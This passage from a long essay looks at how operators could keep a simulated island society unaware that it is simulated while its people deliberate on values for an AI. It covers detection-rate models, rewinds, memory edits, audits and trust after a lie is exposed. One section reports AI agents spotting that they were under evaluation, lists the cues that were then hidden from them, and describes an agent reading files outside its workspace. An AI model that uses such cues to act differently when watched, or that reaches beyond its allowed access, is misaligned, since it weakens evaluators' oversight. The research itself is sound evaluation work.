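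The operators have one great advantage over the forgers of the Donation and of Piltdown Man. They already know about philology and fluorine dating, whereas the islanders start with the knowledge of 1600 and have no metal of their own. The operators can therefore prepare for the islanders to rediscover known methods. They have less protection against methods they have never seen, which seem most likely to emerge in fields where the islanders work harder than anyone outside. The study of the islanders' archive of 50,000 letters could be one such field, since few scholars have had centuries to study an archive like it with so little else to read.

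We can't tell from either case how long a good deception usually lasts. Historians know only about forgeries that somebody exposed, so the best ones are missing from the record.

### How rare anomalies have to be

A simple model shows how demanding a long concealment is. Let r be the rate at which a person notices a decisive anomaly, meaning one that would convince them and everyone they told. In a short time, the chance that one person notices nothing decisive is 1 minus r times the length of that time. Multiplying these chances together for N people over T years gives the probability that nobody ever does:

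P(none) = exp(−rNT)

The island has 1,000 people for 500 years, so NT is 500,000 person-years. For a 95% chance of no decisive anomaly, rNT can be at most 0.0513, so r can be at most about one per ten million person-years, or one such observation in about 120,000 eighty-year lifetimes. If r is one per million person-years, the chance of getting through all five centuries falls to 61%, and at one per 100,000 it is below 1%.

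The rate at which islanders find flaws they can't explain away depends on several steps, and each can help the operators. Suppose an islander encounters a flaw once a century on average, notices one in a hundred of these, and can't explain away one in a thousand of those noticed. Multiplying these gives one such discovery per ten million person-years. Islanders could then encounter 5,000 flaws and notice fifty, and there would still be a 95% chance that the secret was safe.

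The secret is safer still if the community needs several reports to be convinced. If it needs three, the secret survives as long as there are no more than two. With m expected reports over the whole run, the probability of two or fewer is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2), which equals 95% when m is about 0.82. This is sixteen times the 0.0513 expected reports allowed when one report is enough.

| Separate reports needed | Expected reports allowed over 500 years | Allowed rate |
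|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | one per 9.7 million person-years |
| 2 | 0.36 | one per 1.4 million |
| 3 | 0.82 | one per 610,000 |
| 5 | 1.97 | one per 250,000 |
| 10 | 5.43 | one per 92,000 |

This works only if the reports arise separately. If the whole assembly sees the sun stop for a second, one flaw produces a thousand reports at once, and the operators lose the benefit of the higher threshold.

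The model also assumes that noticing one anomaly doesn't help anyone notice the next, which the card experiment makes doubtful. If the first report makes everybody four times as likely to notice another anomaly, and the community needs three reports, the operators can allow only about 6.6 times the single-report rate, instead of sixteen times.

Forgetting helps the operators. If the islanders lose every report after fifty years, three reports matter only when they fall within the same fifty years, and the allowed rate is about three times higher than in the table. A good archive removes this advantage, but the settlement needs its archive to carry the debate from one generation to the next.

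The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If it doubled every century as the islanders' instruments and scholarship improved, the expected number of reports over five centuries would be 6.2 times what the first century's rate suggests, and more than half would come in the last century. The islanders could therefore remain unaware for four centuries and still be likely to discover the simulation in the fifth.

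Other worlds have very different values of NT. A civilization of ten million people would need a rate of about one per hundred billion person-years. Twenty deliberators who live through fifty ten-year terms could manage with one per 195,000, but the model fails for them in another way, because each reset restores the same starting world with the same flaws. They therefore get fifty chances to find each flaw. If a term has a 1% chance of exposing a particular flaw, the chance that it stays hidden through all fifty terms is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The deliberators would forget a discovery at the next reset unless one of them had recorded it in the archive.

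The rate r is the hardest number to find. To be 95% confident from trials alone that it was no higher than one per ten million person-years, the operators would have to observe roughly 29 million person-years, or 58 complete runs of the island, without a decisive anomaly. The model also leaves out anything the operators do after a report and any suspicion people reach by argument alone.

### Agents that recognized a simulator

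Researchers often place AI agents in artificial settings without telling them, and the agents often realize it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models to tell them apart. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

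More recent work lists the clues. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put AI agents in charge of life support on a lunar base that was really a modified version of BioSim, a simulator that grew from NASA research. In early trials the agents inferred that the base was simulated, and Habdank corrected the cues they mentioned.

| What gave the simulation away | Correction |
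|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero on the first shift, because nothing had run yet | Run the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrives |
| Timestamps that counted up from zero | Use realistic calendar dates |
| Two readings in one shift with exactly the same time | Move the clock forward slightly with every action |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Use the names of living astronauts |
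| Sensor names and a reporting style that one agent recognized as BioSim's | Use realistic equipment names and hide the style |

One agent also read program files outside its workspace and found material labelled as a test, after which Habdank restricted its access.

The corrections seemed to work. In 672 later trials, only three of the agents' written reports contained the word "simulation" or a close relative, and in those three the agent didn't claim to be in one. But some of the models also produced a record of their reasoning, where such words were often more common. During the first six shifts, they appeared in the reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.7 in 54 of 72 trials, or 75%, compared with 8% for the earlier Grok 4.6. The figures for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 were 3%, 20% and 34%. The count is crude, because an agent can use the word "simulation" while thinking about how to model the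 equipment, and it can recognize a simulation without using the word. The count also doesn't show whether recognition changes what an agent does.

Operators who judged their concealment only by the assembly's minutes could make the same mistake as someone who read only the agents' reports. They don't need to rely on the minutes alone, because they can also read the deliberators' thoughts.

Most of the cues in the table come from the start of the simulation or from places where its parts join. The zero readings are like a founder's axe with no wear on the blade, and a similar remedy would apply, since the operators could run the island for some years before adding the founders. The sensor names are a different kind of clue, because the agent needed to know about BioSim already to identify it from them. Someone born on the island would not have that knowledge, but a deliberator copied from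 a living software engineer might.

Grok 4.7 was also quick, and in 52 of its 54 trials the first mention came on the first shift, while the agent was looking over the base. The founders, too, would be most likely to notice something in their first weeks ashore, when everything is new and they can still compare it with the world they remember. Their grandchildren will have known the island's oddities since childhood and may need someone like Valla to point them out.

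## Repairing the world after someone notices

Bostrom's two remedies for an error, editing the witnesses' brains or rerunning the last few seconds, assume few witnesses and a fast response. Suppose the shepherd whose boulder moved two metres overnight tells two people that day, and everyone who knows the story tells two more each day after that. Three people know after one day, nine after two and 729 after six. At a thousandfold speed, those six days take less than nine minutes outside, so a human operator who stepped away for nine minutes would return after most of the island had heard. Only software that monitors the islanders' thoughts could act before the shepherd tells anyone.

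In *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument*, Bruiger (2023) objects to Bostrom's worry that an anomaly "spoils the simulation". Some people in our own world doubt that it is real, so a faithful simulation of human life would also contain doubters, and their doubts would not damage it. An error could spoil the simulation only if it were meant to deceive the people inside. Bruiger adds that people whose brains a director can edit are patients, in the old sense of people to whom things are done, rather than agents. He also doubts that a director could fool everyone forever if the inhabitants kept improving their own computers, though he concedes that the director would have the advantage.

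Better computers would help the inhabitants find an anomaly, but the operators could still erase the finding by rewinding the simulation. Bruiger's point about patients is harder to answer. Operators run a deliberation to learn what the deliberators think, but if the operators can rewrite any thought, a conclusion partly reflects which thoughts they chose to leave alone.

### Explaining the boulder, or moving it back

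The gentlest repair is to plant an ordinary explanation. If the ship is in harbour, a sailor can claim that he and his friends levered the boulder across the grass for a bet. The operators don't have to edit anyone's mind, but they must add lever marks before the shepherd goes back to look. A small earthquake could also explain the boulder, but it would need more preparation, because it would have to rattle crockery all over the island and happen before the shepherd found the boulder.

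One such story is harmless, but a historian might notice fifty of them, especially if the oddities always happened during the ship's two weeks in port. The easiest explanation is that the shepherd was drunk, but that lowers an honest and observant man's standing in the assembly, where his neighbours may then discount what he says about the charter.

Removing the evidence often works worse, because the removal can leave evidence of its own. If the operators put the boulder back, the shepherd now remembers a boulder that has moved twice. Written records are even harder to fix. The island's weather log has one entry a day, so a missing page leaves an obvious gap, and a rewritten page may contradict a letter that quoted the original. The operators would have to find every copy and every later remark that depended on it. Each mismatch they missed would make the archive, which the charter debate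 depends on, look less reliable.

### Rewinding and running again

In a full-state simulation, the operators can restore a saved state from before the anomaly and run the world again from there. They also have to change something, because the same state and the same fixed rules would produce the same anomaly, and the same person would notice it.

The operators could correct the fault, so that the boulder stays where it was. The shepherd then has the morning he would have had without the fault, and nobody has tampered with his mind. This requires knowing what caused the fault, and a correction to the world's general rules could look like a broken law of nature, as Barrow warned. If the simulation uses random numbers, the operators could instead leave the fault alone and rerun the morning with new numbers until the shepherd happens to take another path.

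Rewinding leaves no witnesses to track down, because every memory, diary and boulder comes from the restored state. It also erases the life people had lived since that state, and the table shows how much is lost for the island's 1,000 inhabitants.

| How far back | Lived time discarded | Births in that time | Outside time to run it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 2.8 person-hours | none | 0.01 seconds |
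| One week | 19 person-years | usually none | 10 minutes |
| One year | 1,000 person-years | 12 or 13 | 8.8 hours |
| One generation | 25,000 person-years | about 310 | 9 days |
| One century | 100,000 person-years | 1,250 | 5 weeks |

After a longer rewind, most of the children born the first time would not be born again, because a different course of events would produce different children. The philosophy written in those years would also be lost, unless the operators kept a copy outside the simulation.

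### What rewinding selects

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If it resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times for every head, although nothing touches the coin. In the story, no one dies in a reset, because futures that contain one never happen. Operators who rewind a simulation can't use that excuse, because their computer actually ran the histories they discard.

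When operators redraw random numbers until nobody notices an anomaly, they select among histories in the same way. The size of the effect depends on figures nobody has, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose half of all possible histories of the island develop an inquisitive culture, which has a 90% chance of noticing a certain fault, while the other half have a 10% chance. The operators scrap every history in which somebody notices and start again from year 0. Out of 100 histories, 5 of the 50 inquisitive ones survive, along with 45 of the other 50, so the inquisitive share falls from 50% to 10%.

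Any conclusion that is more common in inquisitive cultures also becomes rarer. If 80% of inquisitive cultures and 20% of the others would give animals legal protection, the share of histories with that protection falls from 50% to 26%, even though the operators never looked at what anyone thought about animals.

Repetition makes this much worse. If every century brought a new fault with the same probabilities, the odds against an inquisitive culture would grow ninefold each time, reaching 59,049 to 1 after five centuries. The operators might not notice the problem, because they would need only about 3.4 attempts for each full history they kept.

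Shorter rewinds select less strongly against inquisitive cultures. If the operators went back only to the start of the current century, when the culture had already formed, the share of inquisitive cultures would stay at 50%. They would need ten attempts on average to get an inquisitive culture through each century without it noticing the simulation, and would keep the attempt in which its best observers happened to be looking elsewhere. A society that keeps investigating and never finds anything may also lose interest.

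Selecting for histories in which nobody notices is dangerous, because bad histories can also meet that condition. Yudkowsky's device has a Regret Button that resets almost every history in which the user presses it, but in his story a burning beam kills the user first. On the island, the condition is met if the keenest observer drowns, the archive burns down or the assembly bans awkward questions. Redrawing doesn't favor such disasters, because it keeps quiet histories in proportion to how likely they were. For a single boulder, the most likely quiet history is one in which the shepherd went another way. But if any careful person would find the fault, most of the quiet histories may be ones without careful people.

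An inhabitant could try to catch the operators doing this. In *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008) proposed a way to test their theory that the future influences the past, so that history tends to avoid machines that make many Higgs particles. They thought the theory very probably wrong. In their test, physicists would draw a random card with a chance of around one in ten million of ordering restrictions on the collider. The US Congress had already cancelled a larger collider with a quarter of its tunnel built, but that could have had political causes, which a random draw would rule out.

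An islander could put one black bean and 999 white ones in a jar and vow to publish his notes on the boulder unless he draws the black one. If the operators discard every history in which he publishes, he will draw the black bean, which should multiply his odds that someone is selecting histories by 1,000. Operators who can read his mind can avoid this by discarding that history too and keeping one in which he never thought of the jar.

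### Editing memories

If the operators act before the shepherd tells anyone, they have to edit only one mind. They still have to edit the connected memories, such as his surprise, his walk back to check and his decision to mark the boulder with paint. After six days they have 729 minds to edit, and they have to make the edited memories consistent about who told whom. If they overlook even one diary, its owner could find an entry in their own handwriting about a morning they don't remember.

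The conclusions people later draw from what they noticed are the hardest part to repair. Suppose the story of the boulder persuaded the assembly that a sober, honest witness can be wrong, so the assembly stopped convicting people on one person's word. If the operators remove the story and leave the rule, the islanders have a law that nobody can justify, and the next generation may repeal it. Removing the rule as well would mean editing the charter.

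*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from 2025, proposes much deeper edits. Simulators would alter their subjects' understanding of logic and mathematics, and whenever a subject discovered an inconsistency, they would backtrack that person's thinking and edit it to prevent the discovery. One commenter doubted that anyone will soon understand a superintelligence well enough to trick every part of it, and the author replied that the subjects could be beings of human intelligence or below. Another pointed out that a mind that has to doubt logic itself can hardly work out what anyone wants from it. That objection is more damaging for simulated deliberators, because they need logic to do their work.

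Much of moral reasoning consists of noticing contradictions. An islander may point out that the charter forbids anyone to be another's master, yet apprentices cannot leave their employers for seven years. Everybody knew both facts, but she was the first to compare them. The shepherd did much the same when he compared the boulder with his memory of it. If the operators dulled the islanders' ability to notice contradictions, they would prevent moral objections like hers as well as reports like the shepherd's.

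Erasing a single memory does less harm, because it leaves that habit of mind intact. But the same few people probably notice most of the anomalies, so they would receive most of the edits. Fifty edits would hardly matter if they were spread over the 7,250 people who ever live on the island, but they might if they all fell on a dozen of its best observers. Islanders who keep losing their first discovery would also never get the practice that seemed to help the students in the card experiment. We can only guess how far such practice carries over to ethics.

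Suspicion that comes from argument alone is different because there is no fault in the world to correct. To remove the suspicion, the operators would have to break a sound inference or erase a true belief. A designer who accepts Bruiger's point that a world can contain doubters can do better by correcting faults in the world and leaving people's reasoning alone. By that standard, a ten-second rewind that fixes the boulder does less harm than a planted rumour that the shepherd drinks, though the rewind sounds far more drastic.

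Memory edits also affect what people could reasonably believe if they learned that such edits happen. *What if I went by the Sea?* discusses a traveller who reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. On arrival, a coin toss decides whether the traveller's memories are replaced with memories of the other route. If both routes are equally common, half the people who remember the mountains came by sea, so the memory seems to be no evidence of which route they took. On a view that the post calls Conservative, a traveller who crossed the mountains should keep trusting the memory and conclude that it wasn't replaced, although a traveller with false memories would reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

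The operators' edits would be much less likely than a coin landing heads, and they would target memories of strange events. An islander who learned of the edits could still trust her memory of breakfast, but she could no longer take comfort in remembering nothing strange, because an edit would have removed any such memory.

### Resetting whole lives

A reset returns a deliberator and the surrounding world to their starting state, as in the design with fifty ten-year terms. Afterward, no one remembers what happened, the archive is the only record, and the deliberators lose everything they didn't write down. If they discover the simulation in year eight of a term and the operators reset early, twenty people each lose eight years.

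Game theorists study similar situations as imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets information it once had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form, absentmindedness, in which the agent cannot tell whether it has faced the same decision before. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) measures the degree of absentmindedness by the largest number of situations in one course of play that the agent cannot tell apart. For fifty identical terms, the degree would be fifty.

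The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver has to take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he will not remember whether he has passed one. If he has to choose one action for both, the best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit while following that plan, he gives himself an even chance of being at the second one, so turning off now seems to be worth 2. He wants to abandon the plan although he has learned nothing new. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations do differ between planning and acting, but that no paradox follows.

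The driver does best by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p is two thirds. Reset deliberators could also choose at random. Without an archive, people who begin every term in the same state may pick the same question every time. If they instead drew one of fifty questions at random each term, they would cover about 32 of them in fifty terms.

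They could also work out something about how often they have been through this. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, as Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, presents it, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. After each waking, a drug resets her beliefs to what they were at the start. Elga argues that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third:

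1. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour the first waking over the second, so those two possibilities are equally likely.
2. If she learned that this was the first waking, heads and tails would be equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin afterwards.
3. The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one of them involves heads.

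The rival answer is one half, because Sleeping Beauty always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. If a coin had chosen between one term and fifty, a deliberator who followed Elga's reasoning would be 98% confident of fifty terms (50 chances in 51), while one who held the rival view would be 50% confident.

Sleeping Beauty knows the rules of her experiment, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* assumes a player who always knows the full structure of the game. Deliberators who don't know they are simulated have never heard of resets, so they can't reason this way until one of them guesses the scheme.

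An archive makes that guess much easier. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly rule out any external device that helps the driver keep track, and an archive that passes from term to term is such a device. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that players who know how many actions they have taken cannot be absentminded. Deliberators who find sixteen sets of papers, each covering ten years, only have to think of a reset to work out that they are in the seventeenth term.

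The operators could remove the dates, merge the sets and paraphrase everything, but rewording damages careful arguments, and small regularities would still survive. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study tests that wipe an AI system's memory between rounds. They observe that the system can better infer what it did earlier if the clues it sees are correlated across rounds. Even a small hook that a deliberator always draws beside doubtful passages could be such a clue.

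### Auditing the repairs

An outside judge who receives the charter of year 500 needs to know how far the operators shaped it. That requires a log of every intervention. Each entry should give the date, who noticed what, and every mind, record and object that the operators changed. It should also include the saved state from just before the repair and, after a rewind, the discarded history.

In a full-state simulation, the judge can check the log by replaying the run. Starting from year 0 with the same random numbers and the same logged changes, the computer should reach exactly the same final state. An edit missing from the log would almost certainly produce a mismatch. At a thousand times real speed, the check takes half a year.

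Replaying the simulation will not expose a hidden rewind, because the surviving history contains no trace of the histories the operators discarded. The judge can deal with this by supplying a sealed block of random numbers for each year and counting how often the operators ask for a replacement. The judge should also hold a copy of the starting state before the run begins, because otherwise the operators could try a hundred islands and submit the quietest.

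If nobody took these precautions, the judge can still look for selection in the island's own lotteries, much as Nielsen and Ninomiya hoped to find it in a card draw. *An iterated search for influence from the future* (Stewart, 2007) analyses a repeated version of their game, which suits an island with long records. Suppose the assembly draws lots every year to decide which of ten districts will inspect the archive. The district with the sharpest readers should win about 50 times in 500 years, give or take seven. If it won only 25 times, the judge would have good reason to suspect that the operators had been discarding the years in which it won.

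The number of repairs in each century shows where the damage may lie. Fifty repairs over five centuries would average ten a century, but if they doubled each century, about 26 would fall in the last, just before the charter that the operators mean to adopt. The judge also has to consider the kind of repair and whom it affected, since a dozen sailors' tall stories may matter less than one edit to the assembly's best philosopher. If the edits cluster among people who were arguing about what a dreamer owes the people in the dream, the charter's clause on that subject deserves little trust.

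Reruns can show what a repair changed. From the state saved before the repair, the judge can run one version with the repair, another without it, and a third in which the fault never occurs. Comparing the repaired version with the faultless one measures the harm the repair did. The unrepaired version shows whether the repair was necessary, since many anomalies would have been discussed at home and then forgotten. If the deliberators in that version discover the simulation, though, their charter may differ for that reason alone.

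A single rerun proves little, because two histories can diverge by chance. The judge would need about sixty full runs of each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 26% in how often a conclusion appears, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Those runs would total 60 million person-years, lived by people who are being deceived. Running each version only until the next charter vote, at most 25 years away, would cut this to three million or less, but it would miss effects that take longer to appear. Before reading the charter, the judge should also decide how much repair is too much, because it will be tempting to excuse the repairs if the judge likes the conclusion.

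## What discovery does to trust and cooperation

A repair may fail, or the operators may decide that another repair would do too much damage. Suppose the islanders discover the simulation in year 410. The deliberation could still continue if they are willing to keep debating the charter for readers who have lied to them.

Philosophers disagree about how much such a discovery would change. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* considers simulations that researchers run to answer questions about history, such as what caused the First World War. The researchers would run many histories with slightly different beginnings and look for trends. If the people in one history learned that they were simulated and changed their behavior, that history would no longer be evidence of what unsimulated people do, and the researchers might shut it down. Greene allows one exception, for simulations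 designed to study how people react to finding out. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, written for newspaper readers, Greene (2019) compares the problem to a drug trial, which becomes pointless once the patients learn who is getting the placebo.

Greene's critics reply that people would mostly carry on as before. Greene accepts Chalmers's view that ordinary beliefs would remain true. War and disease would still need attention, and a young person who wanted to become a social worker would have no reason to switch to simulation science. Many people already believe that an agent made the world. The critics add that an unsimulated civilization could also come to believe, wrongly, that it was simulated, so researchers might want to know what would happen next. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* argues, much as Bruiger does, that wondering about simulation is normal, so it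 should alarm simulators no more than their people developing science or religion would.

The critics are probably right about the island's first winter after the discovery. But for part of their case they assume that simulators leave people's lives and decisions alone, and the island's operators sent the ship, wrote the letters and may have rewound whole weeks. The comparison with religion is also weaker here, because most believers heard about their creator in childhood from people who thought it was good news, and they don't believe the creator forged their family's letters.

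The critics are also concerned with a different kind of result. A historian who studies wars can ignore a discovery that doesn't affect any wars, but the operators want to know what the islanders value. The charter's standing question asks what the islanders would want from a ruler who could do anything, and in year 410 the islanders learn that they have always had such a ruler.

### What the islanders would learn

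The islanders could take the discovery that their world runs on a computer as calmly as people took the news that matter consists of atoms, because it concerns physics. Discovering that someone lied to them is different because it concerns a person or group they turn out to have a relationship with.

A baker who has written to a cousin on the mainland for thirty years might learn that he never existed and that software wrote all his replies, including the kind one after her son died. Her son was real, and her neighbours and her bread still are, but she has lost the cousin and any reason to believe whoever wrote in his name. A family that learns the operators stopped simulating a grandfather's boat when it passed the horizon will hardly care whether stones are made of bits.

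The islanders would also want to know who did this and why. If the operators were trying to give a powerful AI a good goal and thought people would judge more honestly if they believed no one was watching, some islanders might respect the reason, or even feel proud that their debates mattered so much. They would feel differently about operators who sold the results or ran the island for amusement. The islanders could learn that their world is a simulation without learning who runs it or why, so two communities could make the same discovery and respond in opposite ways.

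The people who lied to the founders would still be there to answer for it. At a thousandfold speed, 410 years on the island take 150 days outside, so they are probably still in the same jobs, even though the lie is older than any family's memory.

### Trust after a lie

Experiments can separate the harm done by a lie from the harm done by bad treatment. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with what they believed was the same partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. An honest partner would return $9, so passing made financial sense for anyone who thought the chance of getting $9 back was above two thirds.

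The experimenters invented the partner. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five, and participants saw these choices even in rounds when they kept their money. Half of the participants also received lies beforehand, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, some participants received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

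Trust recovered almost completely after bad treatment alone, but not after the same treatment with lies. The table shows, in percentage points, how each message changed the share of participants who passed the money.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, when there had been no lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
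| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, when there had been no lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Apology after lies | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 | +6 |

In round 3 the lies made no difference, because everyone had just lost money or seen that they would have. Once the partner began to behave well, people who had been lied to were slower to trust again than people who had not. This is the most discouraging result for operators who plan to win the islanders back by being honest from now on, because it suggests that honesty does less to restore trust after a lie.

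The last column comes from a formula that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the choices. In round r, from the third to the sixth, the log-odds of passing are a personal constant plus A − B·exp(−d(r − 3)), where A is the level at which trust settles, B is how much trust good behaviour restores, and d is the speed of recovery. In the fitted curves, the share of people passing settles at about 89% after bad treatment alone and 52% after bad treatment with lies. But these estimates rest on only four rounds played in one afternoon, so "never recovers" is an extrapolation. The partner also earned about $12 a round at first with the lies, compared with about $8 without them, but the lost trust would have cancelled that gain within about five honest rounds.

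Some differences between the game and the island favour the operators. The participants were dealing with a stranger who only wanted their money, and the lies had no good purpose. Other differences make the island's case worse. Schweitzer and colleagues expect a breach of trust to do more damage in an established relationship than between strangers, and the baker had known her cousin for thirty years. The participants could also see that the $9 had arrived, whereas the islanders see only what the operators' computer shows them, so they would have trouble confirming that the lying had stopped.

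The experimenters had also lied to all 262 participants in this experiment about having a partner. Economists generally forbid such lies because they fear that participants will stop believing instructions. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* tested this fear by deceiving some people in one study, telling them so, and inviting them to another. The deception changed which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. The results suggest that operators should watch who stays away from the assembly as closely as what the remaining members say.

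### When a medical deception became public

Between 1932 and 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. The men believed they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". The doctors were watching the disease run its course, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. A journalist exposed the study in 1972.

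Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study drove other black men away from doctors. They compared older black men with white men and with black women, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee. They expected men who lived closer and resembled the victims to identify with them more. After the exposure, for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older black men had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to black women, a fall of 20% to 30% from the earlier level. They estimated that the news shortened black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years.

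Other researchers dispute these results. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reassessment in Econ Journal Watch, rejects the theory and the statistical methods, and finds no credible evidence that the study raised black men's death rates. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* accepts the statistics but questions whether they measure mistrust, since black men may instead have had a harder time getting care. Alsan and Wanamaker answer that black Americans' access to care was improving in those years, and that the same pattern appears within the South.

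People who fear researchers don't always avoid them. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey of more than 1,000 people in four American cities, including Tuskegee. Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white respondents to fear taking part in medical research, but they were just as willing to do it. Although only about 30% of all respondents were willing, the survey suggests that islanders could deeply distrust the operators and still keep attending the assembly.

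Evidence from Pakistan shows how an exposed lie can help people who were already hostile. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban, who had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s, could now point to a case in which the doctors really had been working for spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. It estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support, relative to those with weak support. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann write that they expected parents in the more Islamist districts to pay more attention to the Taliban's messages.

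Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's method can't separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda that followed it, and it misses any loss of trust that was equal in every district. They conclude that groups with a motive to spread mistrust can magnify the effect of such an event. On the island, a faction that had always called the charter a trick on the young would look wise, and its other claims would gain credibility too, whether or not they were true.

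In both countries the damage reached doctors who had deceived nobody. The islanders may likewise turn on the assembly's clerks and teachers, especially once they know that the operators played every sailor who came ashore. Anyone might then wonder whether the neighbour who argues so well for the charter is another puppet. The operators could truthfully answer that all the islanders are what they seem only if they had never put a puppet among the residents. A designer should therefore rule out resident puppets from year 0, even if using them would make some repairs easier.

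Neither case matches the island closely. The Tuskegee doctors let men die of a curable disease, and the operators may have done nothing comparable, though the families of people lost at sea could disagree. Patients who distrusted doctors could also avoid them, whereas the islanders can't leave and depend on the operators for sunlight and their continued existence. The charter is almost the only thing the islanders can withhold, and it is the one thing on which the operators need their cooperation, so their distrust would probably affect their work on it.

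### People who learn late that they were adopted

Parents who hide an adoption are a closer parallel in some ways. They usually love the child and often think the secret is for the child's good. The child depends on them completely, builds a life on a false account of their own origins, and has a real relationship with the people who are lying.

In 2019 the psychologist Amanda Baden and colleagues published a survey of 254 adopted adults. Those who had learned of their adoption at age three or later reported more distress and lower life satisfaction than those who had learned earlier, after accounting for how long they had known. The survey can't prove that the delay caused the distress, because families that hide an adoption may differ in other ways and unhappy people may be more willing to answer questions about it. But it is some evidence that a lie about someone's origins can do harm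 even when the motive is loving and the relationship is real.

The islanders would have one advantage over these adoptees, who may find that aunts, neighbours and family friends knew all along. The operators deceived everyone on the island equally, so the baker and her neighbours have not betrayed one another and can face the news together. But an adoptee can confront the parents in person and perhaps look for birth relatives. The baker has no real relatives to look for, and she can meet the operators only through whatever they choose to show her.

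People who learn they were adopted still have childhood memories of real events, and so would anyone born on the island. The founders' memories of the mainland, however, are of invented events. Discovery in year 5 would therefore be a far more personal blow than discovery in year 410, when the invented past belongs to ancestors nobody has met.

### What the islanders could do

Many islanders would probably keep working on the charter, because they live under it. They need rules about apprentices and grazing whether or not anyone outside is reading. Some might work harder once they knew their conclusions could affect another world.

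Others would try to bargain, and could offer to finish the charter if the operators revived the people lost at sea, allowed scientific instruments or let them speak to the outside world. Their bargaining power depends on how easily the operators can replace them. If the operators are willing to rewind a century, the islanders can threaten little more than a delay of about five weeks in outside time. If an outside judge has forbidden rewinds, the operators may have to negotiate or lose the deliberation. An audit meant to protect the result would therefore also protect the islanders, if they knew about it and believed in it.

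Some would refuse to cooperate, perhaps by boycotting the vote, or by keeping a private set of laws and leaving the charter blank. Even a partial boycott would change who was speaking for the island. Families already made distrustful by a fifth-generation quarrel or a lost boat would be the most likely to stay away. Suppose that 300 of the 750 adults trust the operators and 450 don't, and that a tenth of the first group and half of the second refuse to vote. Of the 495 people who still vote, 270 trust the operators, so a group that makes up 40% of the adults casts about 55% of the votes.

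The islanders may also split over what they have discovered. Some would call it a hoax by the mainland's rulers, and hold to this as stubbornly as Onoda held to his belief that the war had not ended. Some might start to worship the operators. Families who lost someone at sea might never forgive neighbours who want to cooperate. In a community of 1,000 relatives, few people would be neutral enough to hold it together, and a bitter split could unintentionally end the debate.

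Concealed refusal would be the hardest response to recognize. People could attend every meeting, repeat their grandparents' arguments and vote for the same text as last time. They would have good reason to hide this if they feared the operators would shut the island down. Greene compares testing for a simulation with playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded, because only a dangerous result would be informative. An islander who accepted this argument would stop looking for evidence, and one who already had proof might destroy it.

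In the trust game, what people said generally matched what they did. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever gave a higher trust rating when they kept the money than when they passed it, and most of those did so only once. But the participants had nothing to gain by pretending, whereas the islanders would have a great deal to gain, so their professions of trust in the assembly would be much weaker evidence of real trust. The operators could check by reading the islanders' thoughts, but if the islanders found out, they would have new evidence that the intrusion had never stopped.

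### Telling them first

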